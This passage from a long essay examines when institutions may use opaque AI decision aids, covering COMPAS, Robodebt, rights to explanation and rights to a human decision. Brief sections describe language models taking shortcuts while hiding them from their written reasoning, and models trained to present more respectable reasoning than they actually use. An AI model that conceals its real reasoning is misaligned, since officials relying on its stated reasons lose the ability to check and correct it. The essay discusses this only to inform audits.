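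Real judges may not be much easier to understand than the sage. Chomanski cites a study in which judges said they set bail by weighing many facts about the defendant, including ties to the community, but in practice mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges' stated reasons are often not their actual reasons, defendants lose less from an opaque score than Danaher's argument implies.

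Governments also have good reasons to want algorithms. Danaher himself mentions understaffed tax offices, which can't spot evasion and so lose money for public services. Engel adds that officials often enforce a rule against some people and not others, which is unfair to those they catch and makes honest people less willing to comply. Better software could help with both problems. Danaher therefore weighs the loss of understanding against better and sometimes fairer results, and doesn't recommend simply resisting algorithms.

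Chomanski's story shows that opacity alone isn't a decisive objection. But in his story the queen already rules, she chooses the sage herself, and there is a right answer about whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose the sage worked for a company, and the company had decided how many innocent people the queen should convict to catch one more thief. Her subjects could then object that the company had made that decision, even if auditors had found the sage accurate.

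The auditors' report is also hard to obtain. A 2018 study that Chomanski cites found COMPAS no more accurate than people without expertise. Later researchers got the same result, but found that the algorithm did better when they made the test more like a real court's work.

### Whether knowing best is enough

Some philosophers think that who should decide depends on who would achieve the best results. On the instrumentalist view, which Richard Arneson defends, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative would. Stone and Mittelstadt also class Raz as an instrumentalist, although his independence condition excludes some matters from the expert's authority. Wielinga and Buijsman report that Holm applies instrumentalism to algorithms that help decide which patients to refer, and holds that accuracy and fairness fully account for their legitimacy.

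The best argument for this view is the harm of rejecting it. People who go to jail needlessly because a court turned down an accurate aid may not care much about the credentials of the company that made it.

David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". An expert may be right about what to do, but other people can still ask what makes the expert the boss. He also argues that people can reasonably reject rule by any supposed group of experts, since they may suspect it of having unnoticed biases. Danaher adds that an instrumentalist who cared only about accurate verdicts might have to allow cruelty to witnesses if it improved accuracy. Caring only about whether a procedure treats everyone with respect is no better, because such a procedure may still reliably produce terrible decisions. Danaher prefers a mixed view that counts both respect and results, which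 seems the most defensible position.

Estlund's argument is weaker for forecasts than for government in general. People disagree about who the political experts are, but anyone can check how often a score correctly predicts that a defendant will return for trial. When an institution already has the right to decide and the goal is settled, as with Holm's referrals, there may be little left to argue about except accuracy and fairness. But accuracy and fairness don't answer questions such as how long a sentence should be.

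Engel explains a similar distinction from political science, in which power has input legitimacy when it comes from the electorate and output legitimacy when it solves people's problems. He concludes that AI can raise or lower a government's legitimacy, depending on how the government uses it. An agency that becomes more effective with AI may gain output legitimacy while losing input legitimacy to the company that supplies the model.

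### Whether an algorithm creates a new power

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that calls for more public participation in AI answer no real demand for legitimacy. As Stone and Mittelstadt read him, this is because governments use AI in systems that are already coercive, and AI doesn't make the coercion more widespread. Courts could jail people long before COMPAS existed. On this view, Loomis faced a court with the same powers, and his COMPAS score was one more document in his file.

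Stone and Mittelstadt reply that what matters is whether there is a new relation of power, even if the amount of coercion stays the same. A new relation arises when a new party gains power over people, or when an existing party's power changes in kind. They think COMPAS brought about both changes. Northpointe gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and judges could rely on a calculation that neither they nor the defendant could inspect.

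This answers Himmelreich, but it should apply only where a supplier's choices amount to making policy. A court that switches to a new drug-testing laboratory also gives a new party influence over who goes to prison, and nobody thinks the legislature must approve the change. Two competent laboratories should get the same result from the same sample. But two competent companies could build different risk scores from the same records, and different people would go to jail, because the companies disagreed about fairness or about how many false alarms to accept.

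Companies that make language models can end up deciding moral questions by algorithm without meaning to. Engel and two colleagues gave four models (Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral) versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. When an observer only had to pull a lever, all four models intervened more often than people did. When the observer had to push a man off a bridge, or a doctor had to sacrifice a patient, Claude was very reluctant but the other three were still quite willing. The researchers then told the models which moral theory to follow. Gemini largely complied and Mistral did to some extent, but Llama hardly changed and Claude was hard to persuade on utilitarian grounds.

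Newer versions of these models may behave differently. But a ministry that uses a language model to draft rules or sort cases may be importing a company's moral views, and telling the model to adopt the ministry's own views may not work. The ministry should test for both problems before buying a model.

Himmelreich and his critics disagree less about practice than about theory. He would rather make existing public agencies more democratic than add new forms of participation, which he says waste resources and create new injustices. Stone and Mittelstadt also want to rely on existing legislatures and regulators. The wider dispute continues. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common objections to democratising AI rest on misconceptions.

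### Refusing the aid or getting permission

An institution that has no right to make a decision should not make it, with or without an aid. If a private security firm started jailing people it thought dangerous, a better risk score would not give it the right to do so.

More often, the institution has the right to decide, but the aid would hand part of the decision to someone else. That is a good reason to decline the aid in its current form, but seldom to go without one for long. A court that wants a risk score can ask the legislature, or whoever makes its rules, to settle the policy questions, and then ask companies to build a score that fits the answers. If a company won't change its product or reveal which choices it made, the court can look for another supplier. But Stone and Mittelstadt stress that nobody is obliged to find a way to make a system legitimate, and that some uses should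 end. A legislature might reasonably conclude, for example, that no forecast should lengthen a prison sentence.

Delaying a useful aid can harm people. Suppose a court hears 1,000 bail cases a year, an aid would spare 30 people a year a needless stay in jail, and approval takes 18 months. About 45 people would be jailed needlessly in the meantime. If the court never asked for approval, it can't excuse that harm by pointing to the company's lack of authority. The court could also seek temporary permission for a narrower use, such as taking a second look at defendants whom a judge was about to detain but the aid rates as low risk. This use could only lead to more releases, so it would be easier to justify to defendants. It would still put some risk on the public, so the court should not adopt it on its own if the law gives that choice to someone else.

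Private companies usually have a weaker case for declining on these grounds. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that lenders, insurers and employers already have lawful power to choose their customers and staff, and need no new permission to use it. But an employer does need new permission if the software gives it a new kind of power, such as scoring what employees write to their friends at the weekend.

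Authorisation can also count against a refusal. Once a legislature has openly debated a risk score, set its limits and told judges to consult it, a judge can no longer decline on the ground that the company behind it has no authority. She may still have other reasons, such as evidence that the score is wrong about defendants like the one in front of her. But if she ignores it only because she prefers her own view of how much risk the public should bear, she is claiming authority she does not have.

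## How opaque models affect the use of institutional power

A legislature that authorises a risk score can also limit how courts use it, but those limits achieve little if nobody can tell whether the courts follow them. An institution may therefore have reason to decline even an accurate, properly authorised model, because the people under the institution's power could not see how it was using that power. The strength of this reason depends on what prevents them from seeing it.

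### Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* traces opacity to three sources, the simplest of which is secrecy. Northpointe kept the method behind COMPAS secret, and when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it would not say what training data it had used. Disclosure would remove this source of opacity, and the obstacles to disclosure are commercial or legal.

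A system is complex when it has too many parts for one person to follow. OpenAI published a technical paper of about 100 pages on GPT-4 and a further 60 pages on its risks. Even so, it can be hard to tell whether a strange answer from GPT-4 came from the original training, later adjustments or a filter that OpenAI added. A benefits agency may have the same trouble with a model that takes in records from four departments and passes its output through rules that staff wrote years ago. Disclosure helps only if somebody also traces how the parts fit together.

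Inscrutability comes from machine learning itself. A model may weigh billions of relations between variables, and its outputs can jump or reverse in ways that people don't expect. In a traditional credit formula, an extra £1,000 of income might always add two points to an applicant's score. In a learned model, it might add five points for a young tenant, subtract one for a homeowner and make no difference for a pensioner. If a bank published every number inside such a model, outside experts could run tests on it, but customers would understand it no better than before.

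### Why the public has to be able to check

Lazar uses "legitimacy" in a narrow sense, for using power in the right way, and "authority" for having the right to use it. His argument concerns power that governs people when a lot is at stake:

1. Such power is normally permissible only if its holders use it legitimately and have proper authority.
2. They meet those conditions only if citizens can tell that they do. This is the publicity requirement.
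3. Citizens can tell only if the people in power can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.
4. Opaque systems make those explanations harder to give.
5. So opaque systems weaken the legitimacy and authority of the institutions that use them.

Lazar thinks that legitimacy and authority come in degrees, and that an important enough goal can outweigh a lack of them.

Step 2 is the most open to question, because a government might follow every rule in secret, and it isn't obvious that secrecy alone would make its power illegitimate. Lazar responds with the example of a town that has a computer pick 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies only those residents and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up a can she didn't drop. He is a constable but can't prove it, and Lazar doubts that his order gives her any reason to obey.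 Lazar also holds that people who can't tell whether the powerful treat them as equals are not really their equals.

The litter constable is a convincing example, but the claim about equality is too strong. A company that pays men and women the same but keeps salaries secret does pay them equally, though its female staff have no way of noticing if it stops. That weaker point is enough for step 2, because a limit on power does little good if nobody would notice a breach.

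### Who is owed an explanation, and of what

Lazar thinks that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person they have judged. If a court jails a guilty man by an improper method, he may have little to complain about, but his fellow citizens can still object, because the court acts on their authority. So officials needn't explain every decision to everyone, but they must be able to give an explanation when asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. Explaining the whole system is often enough, though the more a decision matters to one person, the stronger the case for explaining that decision too.

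This also answers the worry that people will cheat once they know how a system works. A tax office can explain privately to a parliamentary committee how it identifies likely evaders. Lazar similarly argues that armies owe an explanation of their AI to their own country's representatives, but not to the enemy. By that standard, the Pentagon owed Congress an explanation of Maven's part in the Minab strike, even if it withheld the details from Iran.

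Companies owe the public less justification than the state does, unless they are doing the state's work. An earlier draft of Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* distinguishes power exercised in the public's name, on its behalf, or only with its permission. A benefits agency acts in the public's name. A video platform that removes pirated films because the law makes it liable for them acts on the public's behalf, and Lazar holds it to much the same standard as the agency. A shop that sets its own prices acts only with the public's permission, and it needs to show only that the law allows it to do so.

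The explanation should cover the rule the system applies, the data behind it, and whether similar people get similar results. It should also show whether a trivial change in someone's details would reverse the outcome, and who made each important choice. Lazar says none of this requires a technical account of how an inscrutable model works. His argument is therefore mainly an objection to secrecy and to complexity that nobody has tried to trace.

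He does see some loss in relying on a model nobody understands. He compares a community that does so to a man who lives by his horoscope and happens to do well, but who directs his own life less than someone who makes the same choices and knows why. The comparison is unfair to a well-tested model, because a community can have good grounds for trusting the model, whereas the man has none for trusting his horoscope.

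### Robodebt

Australia's government introduced Robodebt in 2015 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Software divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated the benefit due in each. People who claim benefits often have seasonal or irregular work, so this "income averaging" gave badly wrong results.

In an invented example, a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She earns nothing for the other half and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight. She has claimed correctly and owes nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut her benefit to $200. She therefore appears to have been overpaid $400 a fortnight, and to owe $5,200 for the 13 fortnights she claimed.

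Anyone who learns this method can see its fault, so it is not inscrutable. Vredenburgh (2022) points out in *The Right to Explanation* that publicity about the general method let people correct their debts without knowing how the software had produced their own notice. Publicity also exposed a legal fault. Lazar uses Robodebt as his example of a system that applied a rule it had no right to apply. LSJ reports that in November 2014 one department received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", so the government could have known this from the start.

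Explanation was not enough to stop the Robodebt scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. According to The New Daily (2023), it had wrongly taken more than $750 million from 381,000 people. A royal commission later called it "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. After several class actions, the cost to the government has passed $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

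Robodebt's fault lay in its rule, so one explanation served everybody, but other faults lie in a single person's record. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that decided whether sick people qualified for a state-paid carer. An assessor entered "none" in the field for foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. Even a perfect public account of the system would not have revealed that mistake, because the person needed to see the entries behind their own result.

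Robodebt was also inaccurate, so any agency had ample reason to reject it on decision quality alone. The harder cases are models that work.

### What the person judged needs to know

Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation from institutions they can't avoid. On her account, a right has to protect an important and widespread interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and place only a tolerable burden on others. The right to an explanation protects an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. For example, a woman who depends on housing benefit needs to know the rules so that she can object to a bad one, arrange her affairs to qualify, and challenge a mistake.

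Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough for people to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. He had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Most applicants with a "red" score have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't know there was anything to challenge. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions should tell people which rule they applied and the main reasons for it.

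She asks only for a simplified description of how facts about a person affect the result, and free expert help in using it, not for the model's calculations. When Indiana tried automating its welfare system, people received notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as an explanation. This was useless to people who no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing.

Vredenburgh would ban an opaque procedure only when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or concerns something people are entitled to, and they have had no opportunity to learn how to comply. She accepts vaguer explanations where an institution hands out benefits such as jobs. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Their conclusion is easier to accept for a rejected job application than for a fine or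 a cancelled pension, because it is plainly unfair to penalise people under a rule they had no way of discovering.

### When the system is reliable and fair

Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opacity can wrong people even if a system makes excellent decisions. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that picks staff for every government job from a questionnaire. No panel or rival program chooses better people. It isn't biased, the government answers for its mistakes, and a rejected applicant can ask for a second decision by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants to work in government can't find out whether to aim for higher grades, spend a year abroad or stay on in the student union. She also can't decide whether the career is worth pursuing, because she doesn't know what she would have to give up for it.

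Vaassen's example gives officials a reason to refuse an aid for the sake of the student's autonomy, though they can't refuse one for the sake of their own.

Testers could provide the remedy without understanding how GOV-1 works internally. They could submit thousands of questionnaires that differ in a single answer and publish which differences reliably change the result. Vaassen admits that such tests can make a coincidence look like a cause. He also accepts that useful advice depends on the person, because not every applicant can take an evening course, for example.

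His argument applies only to results that people can plan for. Patients can't plan for the result of a cancer scan, so the argument gives a hospital no reason to reject an inscrutable scan reader. The argument also faces a practical objection. Suppose GOV-1 favours student-union officers because they tend to be good organisers. Once the government announces this, every ambitious student will stand for office, and holding office will no longer help GOV-1 identify good organisers. Vredenburgh's answer to this kind of problem is to tell people what produces the desired result, in this case being good at organising, rather than which signs of it the system uses. A student who took that advice and learned to organise by running a restaurant kitchen might still get a low score, but the government would then have learned of a defect in GOV-1.

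### Whether people are any easier to understand

People often reply that human decisions are opaque too. In 2019, as Vaassen recounts, Zerilli and colleagues argued that calls for full transparency hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A hiring panel may tell a candidate that her references were weak, and nobody expects the panel to describe what happened in its members' brains. Günther and Kasirzadeh answered in 2021 that a higher standard for algorithms is justified.

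The dispute matters less when models are compared with institutions rather than individual minds. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that bureaucracies make most of the decisions at issue, such as who gets a loan or a university place, and that they use written rules, records and appeals to limit the failings of their staff. The chapter cites the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who holds that institutions demand reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable". So the opacity of human minds doesn't exempt a model's decisions from the same requirement.

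Lazar similarly argues that an official can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had and whether she treated like cases alike, without anyone needing to know what she was thinking. An agency can meet the same standard with a model, in some respects more easily. For example, it can run a model on 10,000 altered applications overnight, which would be impractical with a hiring panel. People's stated reasons can also mislead. Vaassen mentions committees that unintentionally mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names. An agency that rejects an inscrutable model but lets its staff decide without keeping records does not make its decisions any clearer.

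The philosopher Alex John London raised a different objection in 2019, which is that medicine relies on many treatments that nobody fully understands. For example, psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, but researchers still debate how it works. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain.

Lazar replies that medicine has features that much institutional power lacks. Trials can show whether a treatment works, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same outcome. None of this is true of a court setting bail. The court can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and the defendant has little reason to assume the prosecutor is on his side.

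London's argument therefore succeeds for cases like NICE's choice of tools for reading prostate scans. A tax office is an intermediate case. It can audit a random sample of returns to check whether its model finds evaders. But a taxpayer under investigation can't assume the office's goodwill, and may reasonably want evidence that the model didn't flag him because of his surname.

### Justifying the decision and leaving the model closed

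Some philosophers conclude that institutions should justify their decisions instead of trying to explain their models. Whether a recommendation is right is a separate question from how the model arrived at it. Suppose a model recommends disability benefit for a former roofer, partly because many people in his postcode have done heavy manual work. He is entitled to the benefit because he can't climb stairs, which a medical report confirms, and not because of where he lives. If an official can point to the report, the award is correct regardless of how the model used his postcode. If the agency turns him down, he needs to know which legal condition he failed to meet. Knowing how much weight the model gave his postcode would not help him argue that he meets that condition.

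That seems right about what most people need for an appeal, but the public needs more. Officials can find respectable reasons for most borderline decisions. Suppose two towns each have 100 borderline claims of similar merit, and an agency, following its model, refuses 60 in one town and 20 in the other. Every refusal letter may cite a real weakness in the claim, so the unfairness shows up only when someone compares the towns. That comparison requires good records, but not a look inside the model. Lazar adds that a justification shows at most that a decision was right, not that the people who made it had the authority to do so or used a proper procedure.

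Asking the model to write the agency's justification creates another problem. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not fully explain how the model reached its recommendation, and an official could easily assume that it does. Suppose a supplier penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as guessing from a postcode. The model can avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

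A supplier could train a model to show officials more respectable reasoning for the same recommendations. An agency should therefore ask how its supplier trained the model's reasoning. It should also change one fact in a claim at a time and check whether the recommendation changes as the model's stated reasons imply it should.

### Progress in reading models

Researchers are also getting better at studying what happens inside AI models. A language model contains many "neurons", small units that become more or less active depending on the text. The standard view has been that each neuron responds to a mix of unrelated concepts, so that studying one reveals little. One way round this is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe the activity of many neurons as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognise what a feature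 responds to, such as a particular place or an error in code.

A model's inscrutability depends on current knowledge, so an institution that declines a model for this reason should reconsider every year or so. But knowing what each part of a model does may not explain a particular decision, just as someone could know the job of every clerk in a ministry and still not know why it refused a particular visa. Vaassen imagines an applicant who is told that node 64879508 activated one node and inhibited another, which could be true but of no use to him. Auditors will probably be the first to benefit from a better understanding of how models work. For instance, they could find features that respond to ethnic names and test whether those features affect decisions.

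### Which opacity justifies declining an accurate model

Secrecy is the best reason to decline an AI decision aid. The supplier could end the secrecy at any time, and while it lasts, the public can't learn even what rule an institution applies. A court that wants a risk score should make disclosure a condition of the contract. If the supplier has real trade secrets, it can show them in confidence to independent experts and to the legislature's representatives, who can report on what the score measures and what errors it makes. If the supplier refuses even that, the court should reject the product and look for another, accepting that some decisions may be worse in the meantime.

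When a system is opaque because it is complex, the institution using it may be unable to trace its own decisions. An agency could test this by picking 20 old cases and giving its staff a week to find the rule, the data and the responsible person behind each decision. If they can't, the agency should not use the system to cut off anyone's income. The remedy is usually better records or a simpler system, and seldom a permanent refusal.

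Opacity alone is a weak reason to decline a model when people agree on the goal and trials have shown that the model works. It becomes a strong reason when nobody can check the outputs, or when people lose money or liberty under a standard they couldn't have known about. Testing the model from outside may reveal that standard, so an agency should try this before it gives up an accurate model.

A model that people can understand can leave fewer mistakes standing after appeals, even if it makes more at first. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims a year. It would wrongly refuse 80 using an inscrutable model and 90 using a simpler, readable one. With the inscrutable model, claimants receive only a score and overturn 10% of the wrong refusals on appeal, which leaves 72. With the readable model, they receive a clear reason and overturn 40%, which leaves 54. The agency should then choose the readable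 model on decision quality alone. If clear reasons raised the success rate only to 15%, about 77 wrong refusals would remain, and the agency would have to decide whether giving everyone an explanation was worth about five more people going without money they were owed.

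## Whether people judged by an AI may insist on a human

A claimant who gets a clear reason for losing her benefit may still object that no person made the decision. She may want the agency to keep the AI model out of her case, to have an official decide with the model's help, or just to let her appeal to an official afterwards. Keeping the model out usually costs the agency the most, while an appeal leaves the model in place and may correct its mistake. People often call all three a right to a human decision, so an argument for one can look like an argument for another.

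### Refusing AI in medicine

Patients have the best claim to refuse AI, because doctors already need their consent. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) discuss a right to refuse AI that they had defended a few years earlier. Under this right, a patient could insist that doctors alone make her diagnosis and treatment plan, but she couldn't demand a hospital with no equipment that contains AI.

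One reason given for insisting on a human doctor is that doctors help patients find out what they want. A man with early prostate cancer may be sure he wants an operation until his doctor asks how he would cope with incontinence. This is a good reason to keep the doctor, but it doesn't count against a model that reads his scan beforehand. The model might leave the doctor more time for the conversation.

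They also appealed to bias and opacity, since a patient may be unable to tell whether a system works badly for people like her. An American algorithm, for example, chose patients for an extra-care programme by predicting their healthcare costs instead of their need. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. A black patient who knew this had good reason to ask for a doctor's assessment. But patients could hardly have known about the bias before researchers studied the algorithm, and a right to refuse doesn't help people who don't know they have reason to use it.

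Ploug and Holm's other ground was concern about what AI will do to society. A patient may expect hospitals that rely on AI to train fewer doctors who can manage without it, and may refuse AI to avoid contributing to this. Ploug and Holm treat her refusal as a political act, which the right protects as long as her concerns are rational and she can defend them in public debate. This ground applies even if the AI is no worse than her doctor. People have a right to vote even though one vote changes almost nothing, so she can have a right to refuse even though one refusal changes almost nothing. But unlike a voter, she may be risking a missed tumour, so she should know how much accuracy she is giving up.

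*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* accepts that patients have a right to refuse AI for these purposes, even if their concerns are not rational. But a doctor need not honour a refusal that would lead to unnecessary harm or futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care.

Ordinary medical law lets an adult refuse even a life-saving blood transfusion. The limit on harm doesn't usually conflict with that right, because a patient who refuses AI is typically asking for a different kind of care, not refusing care. A surgeon who thinks it dangerous to plan an operation without the software can decline to plan it that way.

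### Who pays for doctors without AI

In the Swedish breast-screening study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each scan. A woman who refused the AI would need a second radiologist to read hers. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, and a radiologist needs two minutes for each scan. If 3% of the women refuse, the clinic needs 300 extra readings, or 10 hours of work. If 60% refuse, it needs 200 hours, or five weeks of a radiologist's time that would otherwise go to other patients.

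The clinic could charge women for the extra reading, but then only women who could afford it would have the right. If the health service pays, everyone else pays more tax or waits longer. A public service can easily spare 10 hours a year, and should do so without asking anyone for reasons. If refusals became common enough to lengthen other patients' waits, the service could ask the women who refuse to wait longer for their results. The delay would then fall on the women who chose the extra reading, and poorer women could still choose it.

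The cost per patient may also rise over time. If radiologists get out of practice at reading scans without AI, the hospital will have to pay to keep some of them in practice for the few patients who want a human reader.

### A second opinion instead

Ploug and Holm now think that refusing AI protects patients poorly. A patient who refuses avoids the AI's mistakes, but she does nothing to correct them and also loses whatever the AI does well. As AI improves, she loses more by refusing, so patients will probably stop using the right. They propose a right to a second opinion instead, and argue for it in steps:

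1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect patients less effectively than a second opinion would.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
5. There is no compelling reason against giving patients this right.
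6. So patients should have a right to a second opinion when AI has been involved.

Step 2 is also true of doctors, so the argument needs a reason to single out AI. Ploug and Holm give two. The first is that a doctor can explain a diagnosis to suit a patient's worries and understanding, which they expected AI to be unable to do for some time. The second is that doctors come to rely on AI and gradually stop checking its output as they are supposed to. Chatbots have weakened the first reason because they can adapt what they say to a frightened patient, though their explanation may not match how the system reached its diagnosis. The second reason is stronger, because people often fail to catch an aid's mistakes.

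The second opinion could come from another AI system instead of a doctor. This would cost little and could arrive in an emergency, when there is no time to find another doctor. Its value depends on how independent the second system is of the first, since similar systems may miss the same tumours, much as lenders who share a model reject the same applicants. Two systems will also raise more false alarms than either would alone, and a patient who gets two different answers will still want a doctor to help her choose between them.

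Ploug and Holm think the health system should arrange second opinions, and that wherever it already provides doctors' second opinions cheaply, it should do the same for second opinions from an AI. They leave open exactly when the system should pay, but the importance of the decision and the likelihood that the AI is wrong would both matter.

They also defend patients' right to choose AI alone when it is likely to do better than AI with a doctor, even if no doctor can explain the diagnosis. The hospital would have to tell patients how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how staff and the system divide the work. A hospital that let patients refuse AI but never choose it would be protecting doctors' place in medicine more than patients' choices.

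### Principles that everyone could accept

Outside medicine, people usually can't refuse the decision itself. A defendant can't decline to be sentenced, so he can object only to how the court decides. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, propose a "Reasonable Endorsement Test" for such cases. Under this test, a way of treating someone is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse.

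They draw on Kant's idea that people are never merely tools for other people's purposes, and on John Rawls's idea that reasonable people accept fair terms of cooperation if others do too. Someone can dislike a rule without being able to reasonably reject it. For example, a burglar might prefer a world in which nobody punishes burglars, but he can't reasonably reject all punishment, because he also wants the law to protect his own home.

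Reliability is one of four things that determine whether people could reasonably endorse an algorithmic system. Houston's schools refused to correct clerical errors in teachers' scores, partly because correcting one score would have changed every other teacher's. No teacher could reasonably accept losing a job because of an error the schools refused to correct.

The system must also judge people on things they are responsible for. Rubel and colleagues imagine two teachers with poor scores, one because she set unsuitable work and the other because her classroom has no air conditioning. Only the first is responsible for her score. Teresa Wagner and Jennifer Braeuner faced a similar problem in Tennessee, where they taught subjects that the state's scoring system did not cover. The state judged them partly on a school-wide score. Their ratings fell from the highest level to the middle, so Wagner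 lost a bonus and Braeuner lost the chance to be considered for tenure.

The stakes matter because people can accept a rough measure when little depends on it. A teacher might welcome an unreliable score that only she sees, as a hint about where to improve. The last consideration is relative burden, which is whether the system burdens some people more for an arbitrary or unjustifiable reason, or adds to a disadvantage they already have. In Ohio, which used the same scoring system as Houston, about two-thirds of low-poverty school districts had positive scores in 2011–12, while two-thirds of high-poverty districts had negative ones.

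Eric Loomis could complain on most of these counts. Researchers associated with the developer of COMPAS found it accurate in about 68% of cases. Its questionnaire asks how old defendants were when their parents separated and whether a parent ever had a drug problem, neither of which defendants are responsible for. Loomis faced years in prison. Rubel and colleagues think defendants could more plausibly endorse COMPAS for its intended purposes, such as deciding who needs drug treatment.

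The demand that people be judged only on what they can control is easier to accept for punishment than for forecasts in general. A hospital identifying patients who need extra care should consider whether a patient's parent had an illness, even though the patient didn't choose that. Bail is a harder case, because a court that ignored everything defendants can't control might forecast less accurately and jail more of them needlessly.

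None of the four considerations requires a human decider. A head teacher who rated Wagner by the results of other teachers' pupils would wrong her just as much as the software did. The test therefore gives people good grounds to refuse a bad system, but they might reasonably endorse a better one. If judges would jail more harmless people without such a system, defendants might even reasonably object to judges deciding without it.

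### Being judged by a machine as a slight

Someone might accept that a score is accurate and fair and still feel slighted that a machine judged her. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished between respect as esteem, which people have to earn, and recognition respect, which is giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. A judge can despise what a defendant did and still show recognition respect by listening to him and answering what he says. The case against machine decisions can then go as follows:

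1. Anyone who uses serious power over people owes them recognition respect.
2. Showing it requires some understanding of what the decision will mean for the person.
3. Software has no such understanding.
4. So a serious decision that software makes alone slights the person, even if it is correct.

Step 2 requires too much. A parliament that sets pensions for millions of people it will never meet doesn't slight them if the rules are fair and they can complain to someone. An employer who has software dismiss a woman by text message after 20 years in the job treats her shabbily, even if the grounds are good. But it would be no better if her manager had typed the message. The slight comes from the employer's failure to talk to her. An employer who uses software can still do that, though software makes it easier not to.

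Huq adds in *A Right to a Human Decision* that human judgement can be more humiliating than a machine's. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a hurry and may dislike her. She might well prefer to fill in a form for a computer. Huq also cites a German ruling that treating people as objects violates their dignity. The case concerned a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane. People would have given that order, so keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee respect.

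Recognition respect matters most when a decision condemns someone. A judge who passes sentence tells the offender, on the community's behalf, that he did wrong and must answer for it. Software might arrive at the same number of years, but nobody would have told the offender this. That is a reason to oppose automated sentencing even if the software were accurate, but only a weak reason to refuse a decision aid, because a judge who has read a forecast can still listen to the defendant and answer him.

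### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Huq looks for any ground on which people could claim a general right to have a human decide. Humans choose a model's design and training data, so every machine decision involves them somewhere. The right therefore makes sense only as a demand for human judgement after the model has classified someone. Huq considers four possible grounds for it: accuracy, the interests of the person judged, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society.

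Accuracy usually counts against a right to a human decision. Nobody has a legal right to a correct decision, only to a system that keeps mistakes acceptably rare, and Huq argues that machines generally make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do. Flint, Michigan, had a very effective model for finding defective water pipes, but in 2018 it gave in to public pressure and went back to human judgement, which found them much less reliably. If a model's mistakes fall mostly on one group, that is a serious problem, but less accurate officials may distribute their mistakes just as unequally.

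People judged by an AI may want to take part in the decision even if doing so wouldn't change the result. Huq replies that criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers, and that courts can confuse them as much as any algorithm. Someone hoping for mercy has no claim to it, because by definition nobody is owed mercy. These replies show that people needn't speak for themselves, but they leave open whether someone must listen. A lawyer helps a defendant because someone with the power to decide hears what the lawyer says.

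### Whether human review corrects mistakes

The best argument for human review is that people have information about themselves that a model lacks. Huq cites an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when an official took the trouble to look into it.

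Huq accepts that Taylor's case is troubling but doubts that a general right to human review would reduce mistakes. Reviewers would also hear from people whom the system had correctly refused, and would believe some of them. In several studies, officials who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. (That is weaker evidence, because there is no agreed correct sentence to compare them with.)

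In an invented example, a housing agency's model refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 appeal. Reviewers overturn 60 of the wrong refusals but also 90 of the correct ones, so total mistakes rise from 100 to 130. The agency might still be right to keep the reviewers, since going without a home because of a computer error is probably worse than public money going to someone who doesn't qualify. Before counting what the reviewers cost, review is worth having in this example if a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong award. Criminal law already weighs errors unequally, letting many guilty people go free to avoid convicting one innocent person.

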